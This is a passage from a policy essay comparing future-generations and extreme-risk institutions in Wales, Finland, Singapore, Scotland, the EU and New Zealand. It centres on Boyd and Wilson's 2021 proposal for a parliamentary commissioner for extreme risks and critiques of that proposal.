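Jane Hutt, the minister then responsible for the Act, told the committee that the government had chosen not to give people rights they could enforce in court. Several health and environmental officials preferred this, fearing that tougher enforcement would replace collaboration with mere compliance. Critics replied that the Act lacks effective enforcement. No one has successfully used it to challenge a public body's decision, and attempts to use it against planning decisions on fast-food outlets failed. Caer Smyth of Cardiff University thought courts could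 enforce some of the duties, but these govern how a body reaches a decision, not what it decides.

The commissioner's office also has little money. Calvin Jones, an economist, told the committee that it received £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion:

£1.6 million ÷ £30,000 million ≈ 0.00005, or about £53 for every £1 million of public spending.

### What ten years of the Welsh Act have achieved

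The committee, whose members came from four parties, found good practice in places but little change across the whole system. The Auditor General for Wales, who also has duties under the Act, had reached much the same view in 2025. He thought the Act was influencing longer-term planning and everyday decisions, but he found public bodies that had given it little or no explicit thought. Walker himself said that Wales was not on track to reach the seven goals. The committee also heard from nearly 350 members of the public, most of whom knew little about the Act. They liked its aims once someone had explained them, but often felt that consultations were for show.

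Some of the effort under the Act has gone into paperwork. Local partnerships of public services must assess well-being in their area and write a plan every five years, and the Vale of Glamorgan Council said that preparing the two documents took nearly half of each cycle. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned of "future-generations washing", in which officials use the language of the Act while acting against its purpose. A duty to consider extreme risks is likely to lead to similar problems, because a department can add a page on those risks to its annual plan without making practical preparations such as buying spare transformers.

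It is also hard to tell which good decisions happened because of the Act, as Howe and several of the public bodies acknowledged. The Auditor General thought judging the Act's value for money would be difficult, if not impossible. By late 2025 the Welsh Government had got as far as working out how it might evaluate the Act, but it would not commit a future government to doing so.

Howe carried out two reviews, and Walker had carried out none by the time of the committee's report. In a written answer to a Senedd question in March 2026 (*WQ98173*, 2026), the government said the 2022 review of the Welsh Government had led directly to an internal improvement plan. It also called the commissioner's work a leading factor in a 2023 duty on public bodies to buy goods and services in a socially responsible way. The Institute of Welsh Affairs thought it unclear whether the reviews had changed anything.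 Both could be right, since an improvement plan changes little until it leads officials to make different decisions. Howe said the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to produce action, and a count of reviews would not include those cases.

Cost partly explains why there have been so few reviews. Howe called them expensive and said that commissioners relied on ministers to pay for them. The office used to save up reserves for years when it planned a review, but changes to accounting rules have stopped this. Ministers can therefore make a review of their own work unaffordable without objecting to it. The committee called this unacceptable. By November 2026, the office's website had a page, Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026), about Project Ynni (*ynni* is Welsh for energy), which would be the first review under Walker.

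The committee wanted the next government to consider letting the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner. It suggested changing the law by early 2029, in time for Walker's successor. After ten years in which ministers had funded the office, the committee had concluded that their control of the budget threatened the office's independence and the frankness of its advice. The change would bring Wales much closer to New Zealand's arrangements for officers of Parliament. The committee also asked the government to consider allowing the commissioner to bring legal challenges against public bodies whose decisions conflict with the Act.

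The office also faced no change of governing party until 2026. Labour had led every Welsh government since the Senedd opened in 1999, including the one that passed the Act. In May 2026 the leader of Plaid Cymru, Rhun ap Iorwerth, became first minister. Within days, Walker (2026) argued in *A Warning from the Future* that the new government should be judged on whether it chose short-term fixes or long-term action. The Israeli and Hungarian offices ended or changed after only a few years, so the comparison with Wales will be incomplete until the Welsh office has worked for some time under a government led by a different party.

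### How much attention the Welsh office pays to catastrophe

In 2021, Boyd and Wilson checked how often the Welsh commissioner's website mentioned extreme risks. They found the word "catastrophic" in only three of its PDF documents and "existential" in none. In the commissioner's 2020 report, "catastrophic" referred to climate change and the mass extinction of species. The report's summary focused on the environment, jobs, transport and well-being. A 2019 Welsh Government document used the phrase "catastrophic risks" in connection with flooding and coastal erosion.

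Counting words is a crude method, because a team could do excellent work on hospital capacity in a pandemic without using the word "existential", and a search of PDFs misses ordinary web pages. But the subjects of the office's later work support the same conclusion. In Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025), Walker asked politicians to explain how they would reverse the loss of nature, reduce carbon emissions, relieve poverty, decrease inequality, prevent ill health, fix the food system and protect culture. The list does not include nuclear war, engineered pandemics or volcanic winters.

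Since then, Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) has included chapters on food and on artificial intelligence, which it labels a "critical focus" and lists separately from the office's main missions. After the 2026 election, Walker urged ministers to protect people from future crises in food, energy, nature and public health, according to Future Generations Wales' *Wales must think 100 years ahead not 100 days*. A country with secure food and energy would cope better with almost any global catastrophe, including those Walker doesn't name. In the risk formula, this security reduces vulnerability even when the hazard hasn't been identified.

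In November 2026 Walker called for a pause in approving new AI data centres in Wales until there was national guidance and safeguards (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). That dispute is about local development rather than the uncontrolled artificial intelligence on Boyd and Wilson's list.

So the 2021 finding probably still holds for the extreme risks themselves, and less so for the preparations that would help against them. One reason may be that the Act has seven goals, and monitoring progress towards them gives a commissioner plenty to do without looking for new dangers. Under the Act, Welsh ministers must also publish a Future Trends Report within a year of each election, and the commissioner's staff are helping with the next one, according to Future Generations Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026). The report must cover likely trends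 in economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being, which would not include a volcanic eruption with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year.

### A committee in Finland and a think tank in Singapore

Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its 17 members of parliament work on long-term questions and on science and technology policy. Once in each election cycle, the government produces a report that looks 10 to 20 years ahead, and parliament takes part in the process. *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Mînzatu and Commissioner Micallef*, which presented the European Union's own plans for future generations in 2026, lists the committee first among its examples of long-term institutions.

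Finland's committee is made up of members of parliament, so their colleagues have little reason to resent it as an outsider interfering in their work, as happened in Israel. It also gives some members a reason to learn about the long term, and they may use that knowledge if they later become ministers. But members have seats to defend and parties to please, so the committee is less free than a commissioner to raise subjects that voters would rather not hear about. The government's 2018 report on the future was about work. The foreign ministry, rather than the committee, contributed to the study of extreme risks by supporting a 2017 report on existential risk and diplomacy by researchers at Oxford.

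Singapore relies on civil servants. Its Centre for Strategic Futures, founded in 2010, is a think tank inside the government. A separate centre for risk assessment and horizon scanning works across ministries and uses artificial intelligence to help analysts spot threats. These two centres come closer to the scanning stage of anticipatory governance than any other foreign body in Boyd and Wilson's survey. Staff inside government can also see papers that an outside commissioner would have to request.

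Singapore's arrangement depends on ministers who want to listen. If they ignore a warning from an internal team, parliament and the public may never find out about it. The same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so its leaders have more reason than most to care about problems twenty years away, and the centre has never been through a change of government. In New Zealand, the chief science adviser's series of risk reports stopped after a change of adviser and government, which suggests that a similar team there would be less secure.

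Sweden relied on a minister rather than a commissioner or committee. In 2014 its minister for strategic development began a programme called "Mission: the Future" and created a council with working groups on employment, a fossil-free society and global coordination. The minister wanted to keep reminding other ministries about the long term. Boyd and Wilson concluded that none of the foreign bodies they examined could do everything they wanted from an office for extreme risks.

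### Bills in Scotland and elsewhere, and a European commissioner

Imitators of the Welsh model have found it difficult to pass legislation. In Scotland, the Labour politician Sarah Boyack lodged a draft proposal in December 2022 and introduced a bill in March 2025. The bill would have required public bodies to give "due regard" to well-being and sustainable development, according to a Scottish Parliament committee report (2025). The bill would also have created a Future Generations Commissioner for Scotland.

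Boyack's commissioner would have been more of an investigator than the Welsh one. The Scottish Parliament's *Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* had sections on general and individual investigations, witnesses and documents, and a requirement to respond to the commissioner's reports. It also included protection from being sued for defamation.

The committee examining the bill declined to endorse it, according to NEN's *Boyack ‘extremely disappointed’ that future generations bill voted down by committee*. The governing Scottish National Party (SNP) then voted it down a few weeks before the 2026 election. The party had promised a bill of this kind in its manifesto and consulted on one in 2023, as Pickering pointed out in *SNP vote down Boyack’s Bill*. The timing was also poor because the Scottish Parliament had a moratorium on new officials of this type. The bill failed despite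 support from dozens of organisations, as did the proposal for a parliamentary budget officer in New Zealand, which had wide approval in 2019.

A Well-being for Future Generations Bill was also introduced at Westminster in 2020, as a private member's bill, but it did not become law. In Australia, Boyd and Wilson found only a fledgling Human Futures Commission outside government. Foundations for Tomorrow, a youth-led Australian charity, later told the Senedd committee that the Welsh example had created "significant momentum globally", though the Scottish vote suggests some caution about that claim.

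The European Union now has a commissioner with a similar title, but the job is more like a minister's than an ombudsman's because European commissioners are members of the European Commission, the EU's executive. In 2024 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, created a portfolio for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport and gave it to Glenn Micallef, the youngest member of the Commission, according to an evaluation by the Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations (2026). Micallef published the EU's first strategy on intergenerational fairness on 5 March 2026. In the European Commission's *Commission presents first ever strategy intergenerational fairness* (2026), he said the goal was to consider present and future generations systematically in everything the Commission does.

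The European Commission's intergenerational fairness strategy contains 15 key actions and followed nearly a year of public consultation, including a citizens' panel, according to the European Youth Portal's *Intergenerational fairness*. Euronews' *European Commission presents intergenerational fairness strategy* (2026) noted that it is not binding. A coalition jointly run by JESC, a Jesuit social centre in Brussels, was among the groups that had campaigned for a commissioner for future generations. In *Intergenerational Fairness Strategy*, JESC welcomed the document as "a cautious first step".

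Micallef can argue for future generations while his colleagues are still writing a law, which few ombudsmen can do. But he shares responsibility for the Commission's decisions and can't easily criticise them in public. The portfolio also depends on one president's choice, and her successor could drop it in 2029 without repealing anything.

### What helps such an office to survive

Suzanna Nesom of the University of York and Eleanor Mackillop of Cardiff University warned the Senedd committee against making a commissioner too powerful, citing Israel as an example. The cases of Israel, Hungary and Wales might suggest that weaker offices last longer, but New Zealand's environment commissioner does not fit this pattern.

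| Commissioner | Years as a separate office | Attached to | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, future generations | 2001–2006 | Parliament | Time to prepare an opinion on a bill |
| Hungary, future generations | 2008–2011 | Parliament | An ombudsman's investigations |
| Wales, future generations | 2016 to date | Ministers | Reviews of public bodies |
| New Zealand, environment | 1987 to date | Parliament | Evidence under oath |

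New Zealand's environment commissioner can take evidence under oath, a stronger power than any the Welsh commissioner has, yet the office has survived. Whom a commissioner's powers affect may matter more to the office's survival than how strong they are. The New Zealand commissioner uses this power on departments and councils, which members of Parliament often enjoy seeing questioned, whereas Israel's commissioner could interfere with the members' own timetable. If so, a commissioner for extreme risks could safely have strong rights to information but should not be able to hold up a bill.

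That explanation fits the four cases, but so would many others. Suppose someone lists twelve features of these offices, such as the number of staff or the length of the term, and none of them really affects survival. Suppose also that each feature is as likely to be present as absent in each country. The chance that a given feature separates Wales from both Israel and Hungary is then

2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4,

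so about three of the twelve would look like perfect explanations by luck alone. Adding New Zealand as a second survivor halves the chance to one in eight, which still leaves one or two false explanations. Real features are not coin tosses, but with so few offices almost any confident theory about survival will find some support.

A single case can disprove a general claim. Hungary shows that near-unanimous support at the start doesn't guarantee an office's independence, and Israel shows that an office attached to parliament can still lose parliament's support. Wales shows that a government can weaken an office through an accounting rule. New Zealand could guard against each of these failures when drafting a law, however likely or unlikely they are.

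An office's influence is harder to judge than its survival, since an office can last for decades because it challenges no one. The School of International Futures, a charity that promotes long-term policymaking, told the Senedd committee that Wales had balanced support and scrutiny well, where most such innovations abroad had failed. Other witnesses wanted the commissioner to challenge public bodies more. A fair test would compare similar decisions made with and without a commissioner's involvement, but Wales applied its Act to the ministers and every local council, which leaves few obvious bodies for comparison.

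An office for extreme risks would also start without some of the support these commissioners had. Hungary's ombudsman received complaints from citizens about problems near their homes and could sometimes show them a result. In Wales, 55 public bodies have legal duties to meet, and many want the commissioner's help in meeting them. Few people will complain to a commissioner about the risk of a volcanic winter, and no department has a duty to prepare for one unless Parliament creates that duty.

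## The 2021 proposal for a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks

Boyd and Wilson funded their research themselves and published their proposal in November 2021 in *Policy Quarterly*, a New Zealand journal, while Auckland was still in a long Covid-19 lockdown. They saw the pandemic as a warning about larger dangers, because experts had predicted it but governments had not prepared. How far Covid-19 supports the case for a new office depends on what went wrong before the pandemic, and the Auditor-General and a royal commission have since found out much more about that.

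### What went wrong before Covid-19

Boyd and Wilson rightly criticised New Zealand for planning for influenza and neglecting other diseases, but they overstated the case when they wrote that decision makers "had not contemplated" border closure and managed quarantine. A copy of the plan, *New Influenza Pandemic Plan* (2021), has sections on border management, quarantine for people arriving and restricting movement. Officials had also practised some of this in a November 2017 workshop on the plan's "Keep it out" and "Stamp it out" phases, according to the Ministry of Health's *Exercise Pomare Post Exercise Report* (2018).

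However, the workshop dealt with delaying influenza, and the plan did not provide for keeping a disease out for two years. Research Professional News' *Paper calls for public inquiry to inform planning for future crises* summarises an academic paper on this point. The 2017 plan was based on the assumptions that an outbreak could not be stopped and that vaccines would be available, so it implicitly ruled out eliminating the disease. A fairer version of Boyd and Wilson's complaint is that officials had considered border measures but had not planned to rely on them.

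In 2020 Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and Ashley Bloomfield, the director-general of health, rejected suggestions that the plan had been inadequate. The NZ Herald reported that more than 70,000 New Zealanders had come home since mid-March, while the country had an estimated 43,000 hotel rooms. Quarantining everyone from the start would have been very hard, although arranging sites and contracts in advance would have made it easier. In an interview with RNZ (2020), Wilson was already worried about a worse case, in which up to a million people tried to return after the release of a biological weapon. He wanted a way to close the border completely, even to citizens, until the government had the situation under control.

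According to the Auditor-General's 2022 audit, *Co-ordination of the all-of-government response*, officials who met in January 2020 to discuss the new virus learned that agencies had not fully carried out the recommendations from the 2017–18 exercise. Nobody had updated the pandemic plan to reflect the exercise. No central body regularly checked that departments had current pandemic plans, or that the plans fitted together. The Hazard Risk Board, which oversaw national hazards across government, did not meet in the first six months of 2019 or 2020. A joint review by the ministry and the World Health Organization identified 54 priority actions in 2019, but the ministry did not link to the review on its website until almost two years later.

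Officials already knew about many of these gaps from their own exercise. They needed someone to check a year later what had happened to the recommendations, and a team searching for new dangers would have told them little. However, the Office of the Auditor-General accepted that no system or plan could have fully prepared the country for Covid-19. It also found that officials had quickly adapted the influenza plan and that the resulting arrangements were largely effective.

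### What the Royal Commission found

The government set up a royal commission, an independent public inquiry, which reported in two phases. In Phase One it found that New Zealand had been better prepared than many countries, though preparedness was weak almost everywhere, according to The Spinoff's *Covid-19 Royal Commission releases first report* (2024). The emergency system suited short regional disasters such as earthquakes. The influenza plan was useful in the early stages but was not designed to change as the response went on. Officials improvised a quarantine system that had 32 facilities within months and took in about 230,000 arrivals over two years.

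New Zealand had lower death rates than almost every other OECD country, but this does not prove that it was well prepared. Gluckman, the former chief science adviser, pointed out in *Investment in mitigating risk is always a difficult Government decision* that the country was lucky its geography made its borders easy to shut.

The commission's criticism of long-term planning was mostly about the period after the early success. New Zealand had eliminated community transmission between June 2020 and August 2021, but agencies made poor use of the time. When the Delta variant arrived and elimination failed in Auckland, there was no "plan b". Chris Hipkins, the minister responsible for the response, told the inquiry that "we had everyone focused on 'right now'" and that a more detached group should have been planning the next steps. The usual presentist bias, in which voters ignore a danger they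 can't see, does not explain this very well, because public concern about the pandemic was very high at the time. Overstretched attention explains it better, and an office with no daily emergencies to run could help with that.

The Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned also wanted more central planning, but inside the executive. In its Phase One report, *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2024), it asked governments to anticipate pandemics "alongside other risks". The report's 39 recommendations, listed in RNZ's *What are the recommendations of the Covid-19 inquiry?* (2024), began with a central agency function to coordinate preparation for pandemics and other national risks, with access to scenario planning and modelling. The commission also recommended regular reviews of preparedness and publication of the national risk register, but it did not recommend a new officer of Parliament.

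In March 2026 the commission argued in its *Phase Two Main Report* (2026) that better decision-making institutions in "peacetime" would help in emergencies, and it again called for a strategic function at the centre of government, in the Treasury or DPMC. The government responded in July 2026 to the 63 recommendations from both phases. It accepted 21 in full, 36 "in principle" and six in part, according to 1News' *Govt accepts most Covid inquiry recommendations* (2026). "In principle" often meant that agencies would do something different from what the commission had proposed, or would act only if they could find the money in their existing budgets. The National Party's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026) described all 63 recommendations as "accepted in some form".

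The government made the Health Ministry responsible for coordinating pandemic preparation and left DPMC with a broader stewardship role. It also declined to set formal expectations of pandemic preparedness for chief executives. Boyd and Wilson had warned in 2021 that giving extreme risks to individual departments would never be sufficient. A health ministry may be the right body to stock vaccines and trace contacts, but it has little reason to compare the risk of a pandemic with that of a volcanic winter.

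Covid-19 was also a fairly easy test of anticipation. In RNZ's *Covid inquiry report is excellent guide to preparing for next pandemic*, public health researchers, including Wilson, cited modelling that gave an 18–26% chance of another pandemic on the same scale within a decade. That is roughly 2–3% a year, twenty to thirty times the probability of a catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand annual chance. If agencies left known gaps open for a danger this common, they have probably done worse with rarer ones. Boyd and Wilson's argument depends on that inference, because Covid-19 was far less deadly than the catastrophes they are concerned with.

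### From seven problems to seven features

Boyd and Wilson name seven problems that get in the way of governing extreme risks, turn each into a feature that a good institution would have, and then look for a structure with all seven. The office should be anticipatory, central (so that it can aggregate information about different risks), coordinating, apolitical, transparent, adaptive and accountable.

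The 2021 proposal recommends that planners consider dangers at the right level of detail. A plan for "a pandemic" would have been more useful in 2020 than a plan for influenza. Planners could also start from the harm, such as blocked sunlight or a failed electricity supply, and prepare for it whatever the cause. The proposal also recommends red-teaming, in which independent experts look for ways to make a plan fail, and suggests that this might have exposed the weaknesses of the pandemic plan.

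They also object to discounting, the standard practice of giving future costs and benefits less weight the later they come. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a catastrophe that would cost NZ$400 billion a century from now counts today as

NZ$400 billion ÷ 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ NZ$3 billion.

Boyd and Wilson think discounting the future hides the true value of prevention. Discounting matters most for a project that would take generations to pay off, or for counting the people who would never be born after an extinction, and much less for a nuclear war that could happen next year, which economists would hardly discount. Presentist bias and poor estimates of probability better explain the neglect of dangers that already exist.

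Aggregation is needed because departments assess their risks by different methods and miss measures that would help with several at once. A diesel reserve, for example, might be useful after a nuclear war, a solar storm or a pandemic, but a department concerned with only one of these would count only part of the benefit. Coordination extends this work to business, civil society and other countries. Boyd and Wilson see little serious treatment of extreme risks in international law.

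Boyd and Wilson use "politicisation" to cover both short election cycles and the constraints on officials close to the prime minister, who may not get permission to study an embarrassing danger, or may avoid writing things down in case a journalist asks for the documents. They propose keeping the work away from daily politics and publishing it for outsiders to check. They mention a 2021 court case over an alleged calculation error by the Climate Change Commission, a kind of challenge nobody could bring against a risk register they weren't allowed to read.

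Adaptation is a problem because technology creates new dangers while institutions defend their old procedures, though Boyd and Wilson acknowledge that long projects need some rigidity. Accountability is weak because many cross-cutting threats are nobody's responsibility, and the people who would suffer most may not have been born yet.

Most of these problems are real, and the Covid-19 inquiries found several of them. But one institution may not be able to have every feature meant to solve them. Being close to the prime minister helps a body coordinate departments but can make it harder for that body to stay apolitical. Boyd and Wilson want the office to be close to both the prime minister and Parliament, yet free of election pressures, and they don't say which aim should give way when these conflict.

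The list also omits influence. An office could have all seven features and still change nothing, because none of them requires ministers to listen. Boyd and Wilson recognise that governments may ignore advice, but they treat this as a drawback of particular structures, so they do not consider it when they check each structure against the seven features.

### What the office would do

Boyd and Wilson give the office a long list of functions, which they think no existing department has the right mix of expertise to perform. The more concrete ones include:

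- red-teaming national plans, and overseeing exercises for chief executives that go well beyond any past disaster
- commissioning an independent review of which extreme risks need early action and which can wait
- overseeing unredacted public reports on catastrophic risk that look 50 years or more ahead
- examining any major government decision that would be irreversible
- reaching agreement with the public and others on how much risk is acceptable, and including a Māori perspective on risk and the long term
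- working with Australia on large projects, and criticising other countries' policies that could endanger New Zealand
- paying for New Zealand experts to work at research centres on existential risk in Britain and the United States.

The office would also rank the risks by avoidable harm. Suppose one risk has an expected annual loss of NZ$400 million, which a programme could reduce by 5%, and another has an expected annual loss of NZ$100 million, which a programme could reduce by 40%. The programmes would avoid

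0.05 × NZ$400 million = NZ$20 million a year, and

0.40 × NZ$100 million = NZ$40 million a year.

Ranking by avoidable harm puts the smaller risk first. But if its programme costs NZ$20 million a year and the other costs only NZ$1 million, reducing the larger risk is far better value for money. Boyd and Wilson ask for a ranking by avoidable harm in one place and for cost-effectiveness analysis in another, so a commissioner would have to choose between the two methods. Boyd and Wilson also accept that the office might recommend stopping some existing preparations to free money for more valuable ones, which would be unpopular with the departments concerned.

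In a summary for the Public Health Communication Centre, they suggested that the commissioner could build an interactive tool that let the public change the assumptions about values, probabilities and harm, and see how the ranking of risks changed. They had in mind errors like one in Britain's 2017 risk register, which put possible deaths from an emerging infectious disease at up to 100. With such a tool, an outside epidemiologist could have entered a figure a thousand times higher and shown where the disease then ranked.

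Boyd and Wilson argue that New Zealand, though it has only five million people, can watch for dangers that might begin there, such as biological or agricultural ones, and can improve its own chances of surviving a global catastrophe. As a remote island country that produces food, it has a better chance than most countries of surviving a severe pandemic or a nuclear winter. Boyd and Wilson also want New Zealand to raise its foreign aid to 0.7% of national income to help its neighbours become more resilient.

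The list covers several different jobs. Checking how departments prepare is close to what existing officers of Parliament do, but advocating international cooperation and educating the public look like work that led select committees and officials to refuse that status to other bodies. The office would also fund research and oversee the measures that reduce risks. If it helped to shape those measures and later reviewed them, it would partly be judging its own work. Boyd and Wilson say the office must be "well resourced" but do not propose a budget.

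### Eight possible structures

They then compare eight places where this work could be based, three of which already existed in some form. The table lists the main advantage and drawback they see in each.

| Structure | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Risk team in DPMC | Already exists, is close to the prime minister and deals with issues across departments | Secretive, inclined to treat risks as security matters, and open to political use |
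| Parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks | Independent advice, wide powers and clear responsibility | Outside the core of government, which could ignore the advice |
| Select committee for extreme risk | A fairly lasting part of Parliament that can hold inquiries | Inherently political; Parliament has made too little use of experts |
| Separate commission, like the Commission for the Future | Independent advice and clear responsibility | Outside the core of government; may struggle to cover so many subjects |
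| Team under the chief science adviser | Specialist skills in deep uncertainty that every ministry could use | Priorities can change with a new adviser or government |
| Ministry for the Future | Brings the most expertise together in one place | Its minister or party may constrain it; ministries find cross-cutting work hard |
| The Auditor-General | Already exists, has wide powers and reports to Parliament | One task among many, in an office that concentrates on auditing |
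| Futures advisers in every agency | Expertise close to each subject, and long-term thinking in everyday work | Familiar problems may drown out new and extreme ones |

Boyd and Wilson say the separate commission, the science adviser's team, the ministry and the advisers spread across agencies are not central enough. They reject the select committee as a solution on its own because its members have their own agendas and elections to win. DPMC and the Auditor-General would each have to develop a longer-term outlook. That leaves the parliamentary commissioner, who "could satisfy the required features by design".

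Boyd and Wilson prefer to pair the commissioner with a select committee, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. The commissioner would bring expertise and continuity, which a committee of politicians lacks. The committee could hold inquiries and bring the commissioner's reports before members who have votes in the House. It could also make recommendations that force ministers to answer warnings they would rather ignore. Boyd and Wilson are less firm about the pairing by the end of their article, where they say only that the commissioner would "possibly" work with a committee.

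Under the 2021 proposal, a law would guarantee the commissioner's office continuing funding and set out what it must report and how often. A named leader, chosen for an understanding of extreme risks, would be responsible for the work. This arrangement is meant to prevent delay, half-measures and later reversals. The office could also help departments with the sections on risk in their long-term insights briefings. A future parliament could repeal the law, but a government would have to do this in public, whereas it could let an internal team run down without anyone outside noticing.

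### How fair the comparison is

Boyd and Wilson judge the existing bodies largely by how they behaved in 2021 and the commissioner by what a good law could make it. They criticise DPMC for keeping a secret register, although a government could decide to publish one and has since published its list of national risks. They criticise the Auditor-General for lacking a long-term function, which Parliament could add by law. Any comparison of this kind will favour a new office because it has no past record to criticise. Boyd and Wilson partly concede the point when they write that other structures could work if someone designed them to have the seven features.

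The inconsistency is clearest in how Boyd and Wilson assess the commissioner and the separate commission. They give the two nearly the same advantages, and note that both would sit outside the core of government, where ministers could ignore them. Yet they judge only the commission to be insufficiently central. They say that a commissioner would sit "at the heart of Parliament", which is true and helps with accountability, but the budgets, plans and staff that the office is supposed to coordinate belong to the executive.

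It would be fairer to assume the best possible design for each structure and compare the faults that remain. DPMC could publish its work and look further ahead, but it would still serve the prime minister. A ministry would still have a minister, and members of a select committee would still face elections. The Auditor-General could recruit experts on volcanoes and pathogens, but would still have to audit the government's accounts. The commissioner would still be an outsider who could not make anyone act.

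On this comparison, the commissioner's lasting advantages are independence from ministers and an exclusive focus on extreme risks. These matter most if the main problem is that internal teams hide or lose interest in unwelcome dangers, and less if departments know what to do but don't do it, which is closer to what the Auditor-General found about pandemic exercises. An upgraded team in DPMC would have a better chance of getting departments to act, as long as the prime minister cared about extreme risks. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Before Covid-19*, DPMC already coordinated both the reduction of strategic risks and the response to crises, so it would not need to establish a role for itself.

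Boyd and Wilson's survey of foreign examples also has a gap. It covers Wales, Scotland, England and the wider UK, Finland, Sweden, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but leaves out Israel and Hungary, whose parliamentary commissioners for future generations had both lost their separate offices by 2021. Since the proposal relies on Parliament to protect the commissioner, these were the cases most likely to test that protection. Boyd and Wilson called their list a selection, but a reader of the article would not learn that such offices had failed.

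The commissioner may still be a good choice, but the seven features alone are not enough to choose it over other structures, since a well-designed version of another structure might have most of them too.

### Gluckman and Bardsley's alternatives

Peter Gluckman and Anne Bardsley of Koi Tū, a think tank at the University of Auckland, had published a rival proposal seven months earlier. In *Uncertain but inevitable* (2021), they asked why governments repeatedly fail to prepare for foreseeable disasters. Gluckman gave a partly political answer in Koi Tū's *Rethink needed about how Governments manage risk*. He said that nobody gets credit for preventing a disaster, and that if a risk is not on the register, "no one can hold you accountable."

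They suggested a national risk office inside the Office of the Auditor-General. It would keep a public risk register and oversee how agencies managed risk in general. It would be a new unit but not a new officer of Parliament, so it would avoid the strict criteria and the search for cross-party agreement that had stopped earlier candidates. It would also start with an established name and powers of investigation.

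Boyd and Wilson agreed with much of this but thought the scope too narrow. Gluckman and Bardsley's examples included solar storms, a volcanic eruption on Whakaari/White Island, a water shortage in Auckland and the city's 2017 fuel crisis. Boyd and Wilson objected that the report omitted nuclear war, synthetic biology and uncontrolled artificial intelligence, which they considered the greatest threats. They also worried that risk would not get enough attention in an office with so many other duties.

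The narrower scope has one advantage that Boyd and Wilson do not discuss. An office that estimates the risk of floods and fuel shortages soon finds out whether its estimates are any good, because these things happen. For a catastrophe with a 0.1% chance each year, the probability of seeing none in 30 years is

0.999³⁰ ≈ 97%.

If the true chance were ten times higher, at 1% a year, the probability of seeing none in 30 years would still be 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%. A commissioner would therefore learn very little about which estimate was right from 30 years without one. An office covering both common and extreme risks could at least test its general methods on the common ones, but it would be constantly tempted to spend its time on them. The influenza plan is a fair example of how a familiar danger can take attention away from others.

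Gluckman and Bardsley returned to the subject in *Risk listening* on 27 March 2023, after Cyclone Gabrielle and other storms had caused destruction across the North Island. They called for a national risk assessment authority. Gluckman said in Koi Tū's *National risk assessment authority needed to better prepare for risk* that an independent unit reporting to Parliament rather than to ministers "might be a good start". The unit would keep a public register, drawing on a wide range of experts and on scenarios in which several disasters happen together.

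By then both pairs wanted public assessments and an independent body that answered to Parliament. Gluckman and Bardsley still concentrated on assessing risks and getting decision makers to listen, and covered storms as well as rarer events. Boyd and Wilson wanted an office for extreme risks alone, with a larger role in deciding what the government should do about them.

The Auditor-General's record gives some support to each side. The 2022 audit shows that an existing officer of Parliament can examine national preparedness in detail, and the Office of the Auditor-General (2024) later asked four agencies what they had done about its recommendations. But the audit looked at a pandemic that had already happened, and Boyd and Wilson wanted someone to look for the next catastrophe. The office had, however, warned in 2016 that DPMC needed to improve its governance of national risks, and four years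 later the Hazard Risk Board was not meeting when Covid-19 arrived.

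## Objections to the office: neutrality, influence, duplication and cost

### Independence from parties and freedom from values

Boyd and Wilson want the office to be "apolitical", and New Zealand already has a way to keep its environment commissioner independent of the parties. If Parliament treated the new commissioner the same way, the parties would have to agree on the appointment, the term would be longer than a parliament's, and ministers would not control the budget.

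But a commissioner who is independent of parties still has to make value judgements, and any ranking of extreme risks depends on them. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first improves road safety and saves 1,000 lives. The second reduces the probability of human extinction by one in a billion. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the extinction programme saves on average

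8 billion × (1 ÷ 1 billion) = 8 lives,

and road safety wins easily. But extinction would also prevent future people from being born. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, or ten million billion, if humanity never leaves Earth. If each of them counts as much as a living person, the extinction programme saves

10¹⁶ × (1 ÷ 10⁹) = 10 million lives.

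Both calculations use the same scientific estimate of the risk. The extinction programme ranks higher if a possible future person is given more than about one ten-thousandth of the weight of a living one. Epidemiologists and volcanologists have no special knowledge of what that weight should be, so a commissioner who chooses it is making a political decision, even if the appointment was fair.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable is also political. Wilson's idea of closing the border even to citizens after the release of a biological weapon might save many lives, but it would strand New Zealanders abroad, who would have good reason to call it a political choice.

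Boyd and Wilson partly accept this. They write that a decision to live with a risk should reflect the public's appetite for risk, and that decisions about prevention have to balance the values of present people against the rights of future generations. But they think some moral considerations "transcend politics", such as the potentially immense value of intelligent life on Earth if there is none elsewhere. They would like the office to foster leaders who understand recent advances in moral philosophy. A voter could reasonably reply that the possible rarity of intelligent life does not justify higher taxes.

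Cremer and Kemp, who both study existential risk, think this problem affects their whole field. They trace its main ideas to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs. Transhumanists value the prospect of technologically enhanced successors to humanity. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, summed over everyone who ever lives. Strong longtermists think the far-future effects of some choices should decide what people do now. Under the field's original definition, a fair and sustainable world that lasted a billion years without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They argue that it is dangerous to let a small group with unusual values decide which risks everyone else should run, though they don't claim that an unpopular view must be false.

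The critique applies to part of the 2021 proposal. Boyd and Wilson use Toby Ord's definition of existential risk, which includes the destruction of humanity's "potential". Cremer and Kemp point out that nobody can list the threats to that potential without first deciding what it is. But a commissioner could do most of the job without the concept. Almost everyone thinks it would be terrible for a tenth of humanity to die, and Cremer and Kemp recommend studying catastrophes and extinction separately from the question of which futures are best. The office could rank risks only by the deaths, illness and economic losses they might cause over the next few decades. It would still have to weigh deaths against economic losses, as health and transport officials already do. The office could not be neutral about values, but it could make far fewer contentious judgements than it would under the 2021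 proposal.

### Experts and citizens' assemblies

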